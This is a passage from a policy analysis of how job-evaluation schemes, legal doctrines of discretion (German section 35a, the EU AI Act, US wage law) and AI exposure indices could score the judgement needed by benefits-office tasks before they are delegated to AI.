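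For Factor 5, scope and effect, OPM tells raters to consider only "the effect of properly performed work". A job therefore gets no extra points on this factor if mistakes in it would be disastrous.

### How other pay schemes divide up judgement

The Canadian province of Saskatchewan uses a scheme that separates the difficulty of a problem from the authority to settle it. In the Government of Saskatchewan's *Job Evaluation Factors* (2021), problem solving is one factor and decision making another, and raters must ignore the complexity of the rules when they score decision making. Its six levels of authority depend on things an outsider could count:

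- Level 1: the worker follows established procedures.
- Level 2: the worker adapts procedures, and someone reviews most decisions before they take effect.
- Level 3: the worker decides within policy, and someone reviews most decisions afterwards.
- Level 4: most decisions within policy stand without review, and the worker may go outside policy several times a month.
- Level 5: the worker goes outside written policy every week, or writes new policy without the authority to implement it.
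- Level 6: the worker both writes and implements new policy for others to follow.

Two raters can check how often an officer departs from policy more easily than they can agree on what counts as "considerable" judgement. However, the levels describe how an office has arranged its reviews, so the score rises if a manager stops checking decisions, even though the decisions have not changed.

Saskatchewan then combines the level of authority with a letter from A to E for the urgency and consequence of decisions. The Government of Saskatchewan's *Classification Levels and Points Values* (2024) assigns scores from 32 points for 1A to 640 for 6E. Authority accounts for most of that range, since going from A to E at the top level raises the score only from 437 to 640. The letter also does not reflect the harm that matters most in a benefits office. Government of Saskatchewan guidance rates the risk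 to a person's well-being from a refusal of financial assistance at A, the lowest level, even when the refusal results from an error in applying the policy.

The *Job Evaluation Manual* (2014) of SD61, a school district in Victoria, British Columbia, has separate five-level scales for judgement and consequence of error, and warns raters not to confuse them. The error scale runs from mistakes that routine checks readily catch to mistakes that are difficult to trace and have serious consequences. It therefore combines two terms of the expected-loss formula, the share of errors that someone catches and the harm from the rest, and has no obvious place for an error that is easy to spot but ruinous, or for one that is trivial but very hard to spot.

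By contrast, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Compensation Survey* (2013) simplifies the federal system for surveys of private employers by merging supervision, guidelines, complexity and effect into one factor with eight levels, from 100 to 1,950 points. That may be adequate for comparing wages, but it loses detail that is useful for delegation, because a job can reach the 1,175-point level either with inadequate guidelines or with fuller guidelines and less close supervision.

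### Scoring the three tasks

These scales are meant for whole jobs, so applying them to single tasks goes beyond their purpose. OPM tells classifiers not to grade a job from an isolated task, and to rely on the Primary Standard alone only where a factor falls outside the range of the standard for that occupation. Federal classifiers also would not use the same standard for all three tasks. OPM's *Position Classification Standard for Social Insurance Administration Series, GS-0105* (1993) covers people who decide claims, but it refers jobs that consist mainly of payment determinations to a standard for legal assistance work, and it refers programme analysis to a standard for management analysts. With those limits in mind, the scores might look like this.

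| Task | Factor 3, lower reading | Factor 3, higher reading | Saskatchewan authority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, computing a payment | 3-1 (25 points) | 3-2 (125) | 1 |
| B, deciding good cause | 3-2 (125) | 3-3 (275) | 3 or 4 |
| C, recommending on the pilot | 3-4 (450) | 3-5 (650) | 2 |

Raters would disagree about where Task A begins. If the income is verified, the law fixes every step and the task is at 3-1. A rater who includes sorting the receipts would put it at 3-2, because the clerk then has to find the right exemption among many.

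For Task B, one rater might see a regulation with nine worked examples and conclude that the officer picks the closest one. Another might point out that the ninth example, "unusual or unavoidable circumstances", leaves the officer to decide what is unusual. The second reading seems to me to fit the wording better, because choosing from a list of excuses does not settle a case that mixes illness with carelessness.

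Raters of Task C would have to decide how much the office's general policies help. The task meets 3-4 if the analyst must invent criteria for success. If the only guidance is the law that set up the benefit, raters could argue for 3-5. A detailed office manual on evaluating pilots could lower the task to 3-3.

Task B ranks above Task C in the Saskatchewan column because an officer's decision on a late claim takes effect with a review afterwards or none at all, while someone reviews the analyst's recommendation before it takes effect. The analyst's work would make up the lost points under problem solving. An office that asked only about authority would conclude that the late claims needed more judgement than the pilot.

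OPM's *Classification Appeal Decision* (1998) describes one such dispute. Social Security Administration staff who re-examined disputed benefit claims had been put at 3-3 by their agency, and they argued for 3-4. They said they spent 80% of their time on cases where the guidelines were vague, contradictory or unclear. The agency answered that five decades of case law had been turned into written regulations and procedures, and that policy analysts could help in the rare cases that written policy did not cover.

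OPM agreed with the agency, though it accepted that the guidelines could be vague and contradictory and that the work called for considerable judgement. Neither side had figures on how often the hard cases arose, partly because a union agreement prevented the agency from keeping individual workload data. In the sample cases the staff supplied, they had interpreted state marriage laws, weighed conflicting evidence about paternity and worked through tax returns. None of this had required a new method or policy, and OPM placed it all at 3-3.

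Two features of that decision matter for delegation. First, in this part of the scale, the step from 3-3 to 3-4 depends largely on whether the worker creates new approaches, so a claim on which two careful officers could reach opposite results does not by itself raise the job's score above the middle. Second, the level reflects what happens regularly, so a task with ninety-five plain cases and five very difficult ones can get the same score as a task in which every case is plain, even though an office would most want the AI to defer on those five.

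### Judgement items in O*NET

The US Department of Labor maintains O*NET, a public database that describes the work done in hundreds of occupations. Researchers have used its task lists to build several indices of AI exposure. O*NET also contains ratings that look like ready-made judgement scores.

For most occupations, O*NET asks people who do the job to rate freedom to make decisions and consequence of error on five-point scales. The first is how much freedom the job offers to decide without supervision, from no freedom to a lot. The second is how serious the result would usually be if the worker made a mistake that could not easily be corrected. Trained analysts rate the skill called "judgment and decision making". They read information about an occupation and rate the skill's importance from 1 to 5 and the level required from 0 to 7.

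The item on freedom to make decisions measures authority, and the item on consequence of error measures stakes. The latter doesn't cover whether workers could correct the mistake, which the office would also need to know. The skill item has the most promising definition, weighing the costs and benefits of possible actions to choose the most appropriate one, which resembles the payoff judgement that Agrawal and colleagues describe. But one example anchoring its level scale is evaluating the risk of a loan application. Under the economists' definition, that is prediction, and the judgement would lie in deciding how much risk to accept.

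The larger difficulty is that O*NET gives these ratings to whole occupations. A government eligibility interviewer both computes payments and decides doubtful claims, so Task A and Task B get the same score. O*NET rates individual tasks only for relevance, importance and frequency, so anyone who wants a judgement score for a task has to produce it separately.

### Theories of task complexity

Psychologists who study performance have tried to describe tasks themselves rather than jobs. Robert Wood's *Task Complexity* (1986) builds a measure from the acts a task requires and the pieces of information, or cues, that each act uses. Component complexity is the number of cues summed over all the distinct acts. Coordinative complexity depends on how the acts relate to one another, for example whether they must follow a certain order. Dynamic complexity reflects changes in these relationships while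 someone is doing the task.

The wage calculation in Task A has measurable complexity on Wood's scale but requires no judgement. It has four acts: subtract $20, subtract $65, halve the remainder and subtract the result from $994. If each act uses two cues, a running figure and a number from the rules, component complexity is eight. A rater who treats the three subtractions as one kind of act would get four. The order also matters, because a clerk who halved the $317 in wages before subtracting the exclusions would pay $920.50 instead of $878. A tax calculation with two hundred steps would be far more complex and still involve no choices.

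Donald Campbell, in *Task Complexity: A Review and Analysis* (1988), gets closer to judgement. He looks for four features:

- several possible ways to reach the goal
- several outcomes that the person wants at once
- conflict between these ways or outcomes
- uncertainty about which action leads to which outcome

Different combinations of these features give different types of task. A simple task has none of them. A "problem task" has many possible routes to one well-defined goal, as in a chess problem. A "decision task" requires someone to choose the option that best serves several goals. In a "judgement task", the information conflicts or its implications are uncertain, and the person has to combine it into an assessment. A "fuzzy task" has several goals and several ways to pursue them.

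Task A is a simple task, and a Task B file with conflicting evidence is a judgement task. Task C is a decision task if the office can only extend the pilot or end it, but a fuzzy task if the office can also redesign the messages or try them in other branches. Campbell uses "judgement" in almost the reverse of the economists' sense, since much of what he calls judgement is estimating something from uncertain information. His separate question about multiple goals is more useful for finding unsettled payoffs, and a rater can answer it from a reasonably full task description.

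### Hammond's index of intuition and analysis

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond held that thinking runs along a continuum from intuition to analysis, and that features of a task push people towards one end or the other. A task tends to call for intuition if it presents many overlapping cues at once, people must take them in by eye, and there is little time and no known principle for combining them. A task with few cues, precise measurements, a sequence of steps and an available formula calls for analysis. Hammond combined such features into an index of where a task falls on the continuum.

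Hammond and three colleagues tested the idea in *Direct Comparison of the Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition in Expert Judgment* (1987). They asked 21 highway engineers to assess 40 stretches of road for appearance, safety and traffic capacity, using three methods. Watching film of the road was meant to encourage intuition, constructing a formula was meant to encourage analysis, and reading bar graphs of the road's features was meant to encourage a mixture of the two. The engineers' thinking mostly shifted with the method. They also tended to be more accurate when their way of thinking matched the task, and intuition or the mixed approach frequently beat the formulas.

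This is good evidence that a task's features affect how people think about it, but the index has two problems as a judgement score. First, a task can call for intuition even when it has a factual answer, as the safety of a road does. Second, Hammond's team changed how the engineers worked by displaying the same roads differently. An office could likewise turn a bundle of letters into a table of dates and reasons, which would push officers towards analysis, but they would still have to judge whether a fortnight's illness was serious enough.

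### Finding decision points by interview

All these methods require someone to know what the task involves, but written descriptions often leave out the decisions. Cognitive task analysis is a family of techniques for identifying those decisions with the help of the people who do the work. One of the best known is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described in 1989.

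The interviewer asks an expert to recall a difficult case they handled. In Task B, an officer might choose the case of a claimant who said her notice never arrived. The officer tells the story once without interruption, and then they build a timeline together and mark each decision point, where a reasonable person could have acted differently. The interviewer goes back to each point and asks what the officer noticed, what she was trying to achieve, what else she considered and what a novice might have missed. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as whether the officer would have decided differently if the claimant had missed a deadline before.

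Klein and his colleagues developed the approach with fire commanders. In one early study of 156 decision points, the commanders reported that in most cases they recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted on it without comparing options. Some commanders denied making decisions at all, so a questionnaire asking them how many choices their work involved would have produced a very low score.

Experts also leave out decisions when they explain their work. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) recorded three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open the airway, and compared what they said with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with experts. On average, the surgeons omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The list had only five decision steps, so the 73% figure is rough, but it suggests that a rater working from an ordinary task description may see only a fraction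 of the decisions.

The method is slow, since each case takes a long interview and someone must then analyse the transcript. Interviewers also ask for difficult cases, because routine ones reveal little, so their count of decision points is too high for the task as a whole. The method is better for discovering what should go into a score, or which cases an AI system should pass to an officer, than for ranking hundreds of tasks.

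### How well raters agree

Premise 1 of the argument requires raters to agree before anyone does the task. The largest body of evidence comes from job analysis, in which raters judge how frequent, important or difficult an activity is. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, by Erich Dierdorff and Mark Wilson (2003), combined 299 estimates from 46 studies. Average reliability between raters was 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for general work activities, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. A 2002 meta-analysis by Olga Voskuijl and Tjarda van Sliedregt found an average of 0.59.

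Ratings of specific tasks were more reliable, which is encouraging for an office that wants to score "deciding late benefit claims" rather than "making decisions". But few of these ratings were of judgement. A later study by Dierdorff and Frederick Morgeson, using answers from more than 47,000 workers, found that ratings of traits were less reliable than ratings of tasks, apparently because traits are less specific and harder to observe. Judgement demand is also hard to observe, so the reliability of its ratings is probably below 0.77.

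Many published figures also describe the average of several raters, which is more reliable than any one of them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the relationship. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4, a single rater would be a poor guide. Averaging the scores of two raters would raise reliability to 0.57, and averaging those of a panel of eight would raise it to 0.84. An office that asks one manager to score its tasks will therefore get a reliability of 0.4, not the panel's 0.84.

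Raters can disagree about which tasks to delegate even when the coefficient is high. Suppose one rater puts Tasks A, B and C at levels 1, 2 and 3, and another puts them at 2, 3 and 4. Their scores correlate perfectly, but they never give a task the same level. If the office delegates every task below level 3, Task B goes to AI under the first rater's scores and stays with officers under the second's. For a rule with a cut-off, the office needs a measure of exact agreement, such as kappa, for the levels on either side of the cut-off.

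Premise 1 therefore looks achievable for broad distinctions, such as telling Task A from Task C, which raters should find easy. They will have more trouble with the tasks in between, where the office most needs the score, unless several people rate each task and someone writes down how to settle recurring doubts, as OPM did when it ruled on the difference between 3-3 and 3-4.

### From setting pay to deciding what to delegate

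The main objection to using these scores for delegation is that they were designed to set grades and pay. A pay scheme succeeds if it puts jobs in a defensible order and similar jobs in the same grade, which it can do without predicting mistakes. OPM explicitly excludes the volume of work and the quality of performance from the grade, and Factor 5 excludes the effect of errors, so most of what determines expected loss is missing. Under the testing standards quoted earlier, using such a scheme for delegation requires new evidence.

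Scoring a whole job can also hide how much judgement one of its tasks requires. Under OPM's rules, higher-level duties can determine the grade only if they take up at least a quarter of the worker's time, among other conditions. An officer who computes payments from Monday to Thursday and decides late claims on Friday spends only 20% of the week on Task B. The grade could therefore reflect only the payment work, and an office that delegated by grade would delegate the late claims too.

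Scoring tasks separately avoids this, and the wording of Factor 3 allows it, since "Guidelines are available but have gaps" fits a task as naturally as a job. An office could keep the five levels, drop the points and the other eight factors, and have two or three people score each task from a description that an experienced officer has corrected.

Factor 3 does not score the consequences of errors, which is an advantage when testing whether judgement predicts AI failure. If AI made more harmful mistakes on tasks rated 3-3 than on tasks rated 3-1, the pattern could not be a result of harmful tasks receiving extra points. Saskatchewan's combined decision-making score would not allow the same conclusion, because it already includes the consequences of errors.

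## Legal discretion as a limit on automation

Since 2017, German law has used discretion as a test of which official decisions a machine may take alone. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, covers administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases, such as permits or fee notices. An authority may issue one entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Job evaluation recognises several levels of judgement, but under section 35a any discretion rules out full automation.

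### Discretion, margins of assessment and undefined terms

German lawyers divide a rule into its conditions and its consequence, and discretion concerns the consequence. Suppose a statute provides that an authority "may" close a restaurant if its kitchen is dirty. An officer who finds a dirty kitchen can close the restaurant, set a deadline for cleaning it or do nothing. A court checks whether the officer recognised that there was a choice, stayed within the statute's limits and followed the statute's purpose, but it cannot replace a lawful choice with one it prefers.

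A margin of assessment exists where a condition in a legal rule contains a vague term and the authority has the last word on whether the facts meet it. The usual example is an examination, where a court can check that the examiners followed the procedure and read the whole answer, but does not mark it again. German courts accept such margins only in exceptional cases. They treat most vague conditions, such as whether a trader is "reliable", as undefined legal terms, which they interpret and apply themselves.

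| | Part of the rule left open | Example | What a court reviews | Full automation under section 35a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Consequence | Whether to close a dirty restaurant | Only errors in using the discretion | No |
| Margin of assessment | Condition | The grade for an essay | Procedure, facts and general standards | No |
| Undefined legal term | Condition | Whether a trader is reliable | The whole decision | Disputed |

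All three leave the officer something to decide, so they are rule gaps in the sense used earlier. The German distinction depends on whether the agency or the court has the final say, which concerns authority more than how much judgement the task requires.

### Reasons for the limit

Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, trace the limit to the finance committee of the German parliament. The committee argued that exercising discretion and assessing an individual situation both require an act of human will. Ludwigs and Velling think this argument also reflects a concern that automated systems cannot yet do justice to the individual case. Better software could resolve that concern, but it would not meet the committee's requirement for an act of human will.

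German law already accepts some decisions that nobody made, which weakens the argument from human will. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, point to deemed approval, where an application counts as granted once the authority has let a deadline pass. Defenders of automation also reply that officials exercise their will when they decide to automate a procedure. But that decision covers the procedure as a whole, while discretion is supposed to respond to the particular case.

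The requirement of a legal provision has a more practical purpose. When the law changes, programmers must rewrite the software that runs a procedure, which can take considerable time. Section 35a therefore lets lawmakers, not the authority, decide where to accept that delay. The requirement also fits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, unless an exception such as a national law applies.

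Authorities have made little use of section 35a, mainly for broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. Its limit is also weaker than the wording suggests, because a more specific statute can override it. Ludwigs and Velling therefore describe it as a warning to lawmakers. Automating a decision without the necessary legal provision usually makes the decision unlawful but not void, whereas automating one that requires discretion may make it void.

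### The rules for tax and benefits

Section 35a does not apply to tax offices or to offices that administer benefits under the social code. Their own codes allow full automation as long as there is "no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials", in Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's translation of the tax provision. That wording does not mention discretion or a margin of assessment. But the finance committee said in its explanation of the social-code rule that an official must handle a case if it involves either, or if a machine cannot apply the legal condition to the facts.

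The rule for benefits therefore depends partly on what software can do. In 2017 few systems could have interpreted a claimant's letter about a stay in hospital. Language models now can, so more decisions may qualify for automation without a change to the statute.

The tax code also provides for deferral to an official. A return leaves the automated procedure if risk-management software flags it, staff pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer uses a special field to explain why an official should look at it. The tax authorities keep the software's criteria confidential. Under the social code and the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority must consider any relevant facts a person reports that the automated procedure would miss.

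### Applying the test to Tasks A and B

Task A passes under either wording, because only one payment is lawful once the office has verified a claimant's income. Ludwigs and Velling give a similar example of what the social code permits: the mechanical adjustment of benefit amounts across many similar cases. But if a claimant writes that one deposit was a friend repaying a loan, the office must take this into account, and an officer may have to look at the file.

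Task B is harder to classify, and German law has a close equivalent. Under section 27 of the social code's tenth book, a person who missed a statutory deadline "without fault" is entitled, on application, to be treated as if they had met it. The office has no choice about the consequence, and "without fault" is an undefined legal term that courts review in full, so the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment by the criteria of section 35a. But if the office itself set the deadline, the same code provides only that it "may" grant an extension, which makes the decision discretionary. Two claimants with identical hospital letters could therefore be classified differently, although the officer would read the same evidence and ask much the same question about each.

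American law treats "good cause" differently again. In *Smith v. Berryhill* (2019), the US Supreme Court allowed a claimant to go to court to challenge the dismissal of a late appeal, but expected judges to review the overall conclusion only for abuse of discretion. Whether "good cause" counts as discretion therefore depends on the legal system's rules about review, so a rater could not tell from a description of the task.

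The classification of "good cause" matters most when the AI is wrong. If it is an undefined legal term, a court that disagrees with a refusal can apply the term itself, but if it confers discretion, a harsh refusal within the permitted range stands. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one interpretation that lawmakers wanted to limit section 35a to situations that computers could manage easily and courts could review in full. In the expected-loss formula, full review raises d, the share of errors that someone catches, but only for claimants who go to court, and a claimant who has already missed one deadline may well miss the deadline for going to court.

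Some German scholars would extend the exclusion to difficult undefined terms, such as "prevailing public interest". They argue that a term's complexity makes its application hard to automate, regardless of how closely courts review it. This is persuasive as a claim about how much judgement a task requires, but Ludwigs and Velling reject it as a reading of section 35a because neither the wording nor the legislative history supports it.

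Scholars also disagree about discretion "reduced to zero", where a statute grants a choice but only one outcome would be lawful. Ludwigs and Velling would allow automation if the reduction comes from administrative guidelines or other general reasons, but not if it comes from the details of one case. An authority could then automate a discretionary decision by first writing guidelines that leave only one lawful outcome. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides, describes a draft state law with a similar approach. The draft bars fully automated AI decisions where there is discretion, except where there is a settled practice for exercising that discretion.

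### Reforms in Germany and Austria

Bavaria has dropped discretion as a limit on automation. The Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), a bill the state government introduced in July, permits fully automatic administrative acts and the use of AI, subject to other legal requirements, and does not exclude discretionary decisions. The state parliament has since passed it, the weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung reported. Florian Herrmann, the minister responsible, named subsidies, procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as the most sensible early uses. Other Bavarian rules still require authorities to check automated systems regularly for suitability and objectivity, and to protect people affected by AI through controls and legal remedies.

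The opposition's objections resembled the everyday rule about routine and judgement. Johannes Becher of the Greens accepted automation for standard procedures but wanted people to decide where experience and a delicate touch matter. Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits, which would move the work from offices to courts.

Other lawmakers have kept the limit. Baden-Württemberg (2025) drafted a law that would let authorities use AI to issue administrative acts only where they have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The federal interior ministry has drafted a wider reform of the Administrative Procedure Act. *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026) reports that it would introduce deemed approval for businesses after three months, which would produce more decisions without an act of human will.

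Austria started with a stricter rule that a person had to approve every official decision. On 23 September 2026, the lower house of its parliament voted to let authorities issue written decisions automatically, using fixed rules or AI. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the state secretary for digitalisation gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The reform also covers benefits that people receive without applying. *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026) mentions family allowance as a model.

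### Decision support and the SCHUFA ruling

Section 35a applies only if no person takes part in the decision. An office that could not automate Task B might still have an AI system read every file, recommend a result and draft the letter, as long as an officer made the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find few barriers to such support in German law. Germany's migration office, for example, has analysed refugees' language samples since 2017 to help determine where they come from. In July 2026 the federal cabinet backed a bill that would give authorities more scope to use AI in asylum and visa cases, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026).

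A yes-or-no test like this gives an office a reason to keep an officer in the procedure, but no reason to make sure the officer uses judgement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop exercising their discretion and accept whatever the software recommends. Premise 4 of the argument for keeping high-scoring tasks with people would then be false, even though the office had complied with section 35a.

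The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the data secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

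The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could have avoided the duty to explain by saying that the lender made the decision.

The case did not concern a public authority, but its reasoning could extend to the benefits office. If officers approve nearly every recommendation on late claims, a claimant could argue that the AI system decides them. However, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, citing a commentary on the ruling, note that it is fairly easy to establish whether a person took part but much harder to prove how far a recommendation influenced that person. An agreement rate of 98% could mean that officers do not read the files, or that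 they read them carefully and the recommendations are good.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes influence into account from the start. It imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and granting or reducing them. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Under the text adopted in 2024, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

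- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions. The Act's introductory recitals give examples of narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications.

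Sorting the letters in Task B would probably qualify for the exemption, but recommending whether to accept a claimant's excuse probably would not. An AI agent that computed and issued the payments in Task A would also have trouble qualifying, because its output determines what people receive. A task that requires little judgement may therefore not count as "procedural".

### The US test of "discretion and independent judgment"

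American wage law has a more detailed test, though for a different purpose. Employers need not pay overtime to certain administrative employees if, among other conditions, their main duty includes "discretion and independent judgment with respect to matters of significance". The regulation, 29 CFR 541.202, describes this as comparing possible courses of action and deciding after considering them. It lists ten factors, which ask whether the employee:

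- has authority to make, affect, interpret or implement management policies
- carries out major assignments
- does work that substantially affects the business
- can commit the employer in matters with a significant financial impact
- can depart from established policies without prior approval
- can negotiate for the company and bind it on significant matters
- gives management expert advice
- helps to plan business objectives
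- investigates and resolves significant matters for management
- represents the company in complaints or disputes

The list of ten factors is not exhaustive and has no points or weights. When the Department of Labor issued the current rule in 2004, it observed that courts generally found enough discretion when an employee met two or three factors. Most of the factors measure authority or importance, and an employee could meet several through seniority alone.

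The rest of the regulation is more useful for measuring how much judgement a task requires. Skill in applying well-established techniques from a manual does not count as discretion, nor does routine clerical work. A recommendation can count even if a superior reviews it and sometimes rejects it. The regulation also separates judgement from stakes. A messenger who carries large sums of money does not exercise discretion merely because losing the money would hurt the employer.

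The table applies the criteria of the three laws to the office's tasks, ignoring the question of which country the office is in.

| Task | Section 35a | AI Act, Article 6(3) | US wage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, computing a payment | Automation possible | Exemption doubtful | No discretion |
| B, deciding good cause | Depends on who set the deadline | Exemption unlikely | Arguable |
| C, recommending on the pilot | Outside the rule | Not a listed high-risk use | Probably discretion |

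Task C requires the most judgement of the three, but section 35a does not restrict its automation, because a recommendation to managers is not a binding decision about an individual. The AI Act leaves it off the high-risk list for a similar reason. Both laws are meant to protect people from decisions that affect them, so a manager cannot use either to determine how much judgement a task requires.

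### Accountability and consistency

The usual argument for keeping discretion with people is that somebody must answer for the result. The Austrian rights group epicenter.works (2026) accepts that AI can make administration more efficient, but insists that final responsibility for state decisions must stay with people. Bavaria's association of administrative judges, the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen (2026), made a more specific objection in a letter about the state's bill. An authority has to give reasons for a discretionary decision, and a court reviews the considerations behind it. The association asked which considerations a court should review if nobody knows how the AI reached its result.

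A language model can write fluent reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced the decision. Officers also justify decisions after the fact, and Herrmann pointed out that people are fallible too and make decisions that courts overturn. But a court can question an officer about a particular file, and a manager can retrain an officer whose answers are poor. The authority would need some equivalent for an AI system, such as a record of the evidence it used and an official who can reopen the case.

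Consistency is the best argument for automating discretionary decisions. Two claimants with the same illness should not get different results because different officials handled their files, and a single system could apply the same policy to both. The office can test whether it does by submitting the same file several times with small changes in wording. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it applied one unlawful method of estimating income to hundreds of thousands of people. Under German law, an authority also commits a legal error if it follows a fixed policy without considering unusual circumstances, because it has not exercised its discretion properly.

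The argument from accountability supports requiring reasons that a court can test and an official with the power and time to change the result, but it does not show that an official must decide every file. The argument from consistency is strongest for ordinary files that guidelines already cover and weakest for circumstances nobody foresaw.

Ludwigs and Velling mention a compromise from German practice, in which authorities may automate a procedure but send every refusal of a favourable decision to an official. In Task B, the AI system could accept a plain hospital letter by itself, but an officer would decide whenever the system proposed a refusal. The officer would see some easy refusals, and nobody would check the claims that the system wrongly accepted. That may be acceptable to the benefits office, since a claimant accepted by mistake usually gets only a hearing on the merits, whereas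 one refused by mistake may lose the benefit.

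## What occupational exposure and delegability indices measure

Economists have scored almost every occupation for how far computers or AI could affect it. Several of these indices are free to download, and the recent ones also rate single tasks, which the pay schemes do not. The indices measure what AI could speed up or carry out, which depends on the software as well as the task. A task can score high whether it needs a great deal of judgement or almost none, so an office that wants judgement scores can't save itself months of work by using one of these indices instead.

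### Routine and non-routine tasks

The everyday rule about routine work and judgement resembles a theory in economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace workers in routine tasks, which people can do by following explicit rules, and complement workers in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. They meant the theory to explain how the demand for skills had changed since the 1960s, and it gave employers no guidance on what to delegate.

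"Routine" in this sense is close to requiring little judgement, but the non-routine category mixes tasks that require tacit skill, such as reading a scan, with tasks where the rules don't settle the answer, such as sentencing. Programmers could automate neither kind in 2003, so economists had less need to distinguish them than an office does today.

Later indices tried to estimate the effect of automation directly. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe how Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand and trained a statistical classifier to estimate the probability of computerisation for 702. According to *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, social skills, creativity, and perception and manipulation predicted machine ability well. Manipulation means handling objects, so an occupation could seem hard to computerise because it required manual dexterity.

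In 2021, Edward Felten and colleagues linked ten areas of AI, such as image recognition, to the 52 human abilities in O*NET. They scored each occupation by the abilities it needs rather than by its tasks. Strong written comprehension therefore counts the same toward an occupation's score whether workers use it to apply a detailed manual or to write a new policy.

### The test of half the time saved

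*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most influential index since the arrival of large language models. It counts a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time a worker needs for it by at least half, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Raters chose between three main labels: no exposure, direct exposure (a chatbot is enough), and exposure only with additional software built on the model. About 15% of US workers' tasks were directly exposed, and between 47% and 56% were exposed once the raters allowed for additional software.

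A model can save time on a task even if a person still makes the decision. In one example given to the raters, an allergist prescribes medication. The correct label was exposure with additional software, because a model could suggest diagnoses and write the prescription. According to the explanation, a person still had to use judgement to make the final decision. Another example, a computer scientist applying "theoretical expertise and innovation" to create new technology, was labelled direct exposure. Both tasks need plenty of judgement, but the labels don't show how much.

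Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both human raters and GPT-4 tended to have difficulty rating certain kinds of work, including tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy, such as making decisions or counselling. A rater could reasonably call such a task exposed because the model can do most of the work, or unexposed because the remaining step takes most of the time. An office looking for a judgement score would want help with these same tasks.

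Much of the agreement between the raters could also have come from chance. People and GPT-4 gave the same answer on direct exposure for 80.8% of tasks. But people called only about 15% of tasks directly exposed and GPT-4 about 14%, so two raters guessing at those rates would agree on (0.15 × 0.14) + (0.85 × 0.86), or about 75.2%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.808 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or roughly 0.23. Averaging the ratings over a whole occupation gave much closer agreement, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out. These averages are useful for studying the labour market, but less so for an office deciding whether to delegate a particular task.

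The scores do not match the everyday rule either. On a scale from 0 to 1, average exposure was 0.06 in jobs that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, and 0.47 in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. Much of this gap reflects physical work, which a chatbot cannot do. Writing and programming skills were associated with higher exposure, and science and critical thinking skills with lower exposure. The result for critical thinking offers some support for the view that judgement resists AI, but O*NET defines critical thinking as using logic to find the strengths and weaknesses of different solutions, which can be just as necessary for a problem with one right answer.

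### The Agent Delegability Index

An agent that can open files, run programs and send messages may do more than save a worker time. The Agent Delegability Index, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published in October 2026, covers agents of this kind. For each task in O*NET, two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, read the occupation's title, the task and a description of current AI agents, and then chose one of four levels:

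- Level 0, no meaningful role: the agent can neither do nor noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
- Level 1, augmentation: a person does the task, with help from the AI at each step.
- Level 2, partial delegation: the agent carries out substantial steps by itself, but a person must do at least one essential step or review the work before use.
- Level 3, full delegation: the agent completes the task as well as a competent worker would, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

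The models also flagged four kinds of barrier. A physical barrier means the task needs someone to be present or to handle things. An accountability barrier means law, a licence or liability requires a person to do the work or sign it. A trust barrier means the task depends on trust, care or persuasion in person, and an access barrier means it depends on systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach. The models were to count legal limits only as a barrier, without lowering the level.

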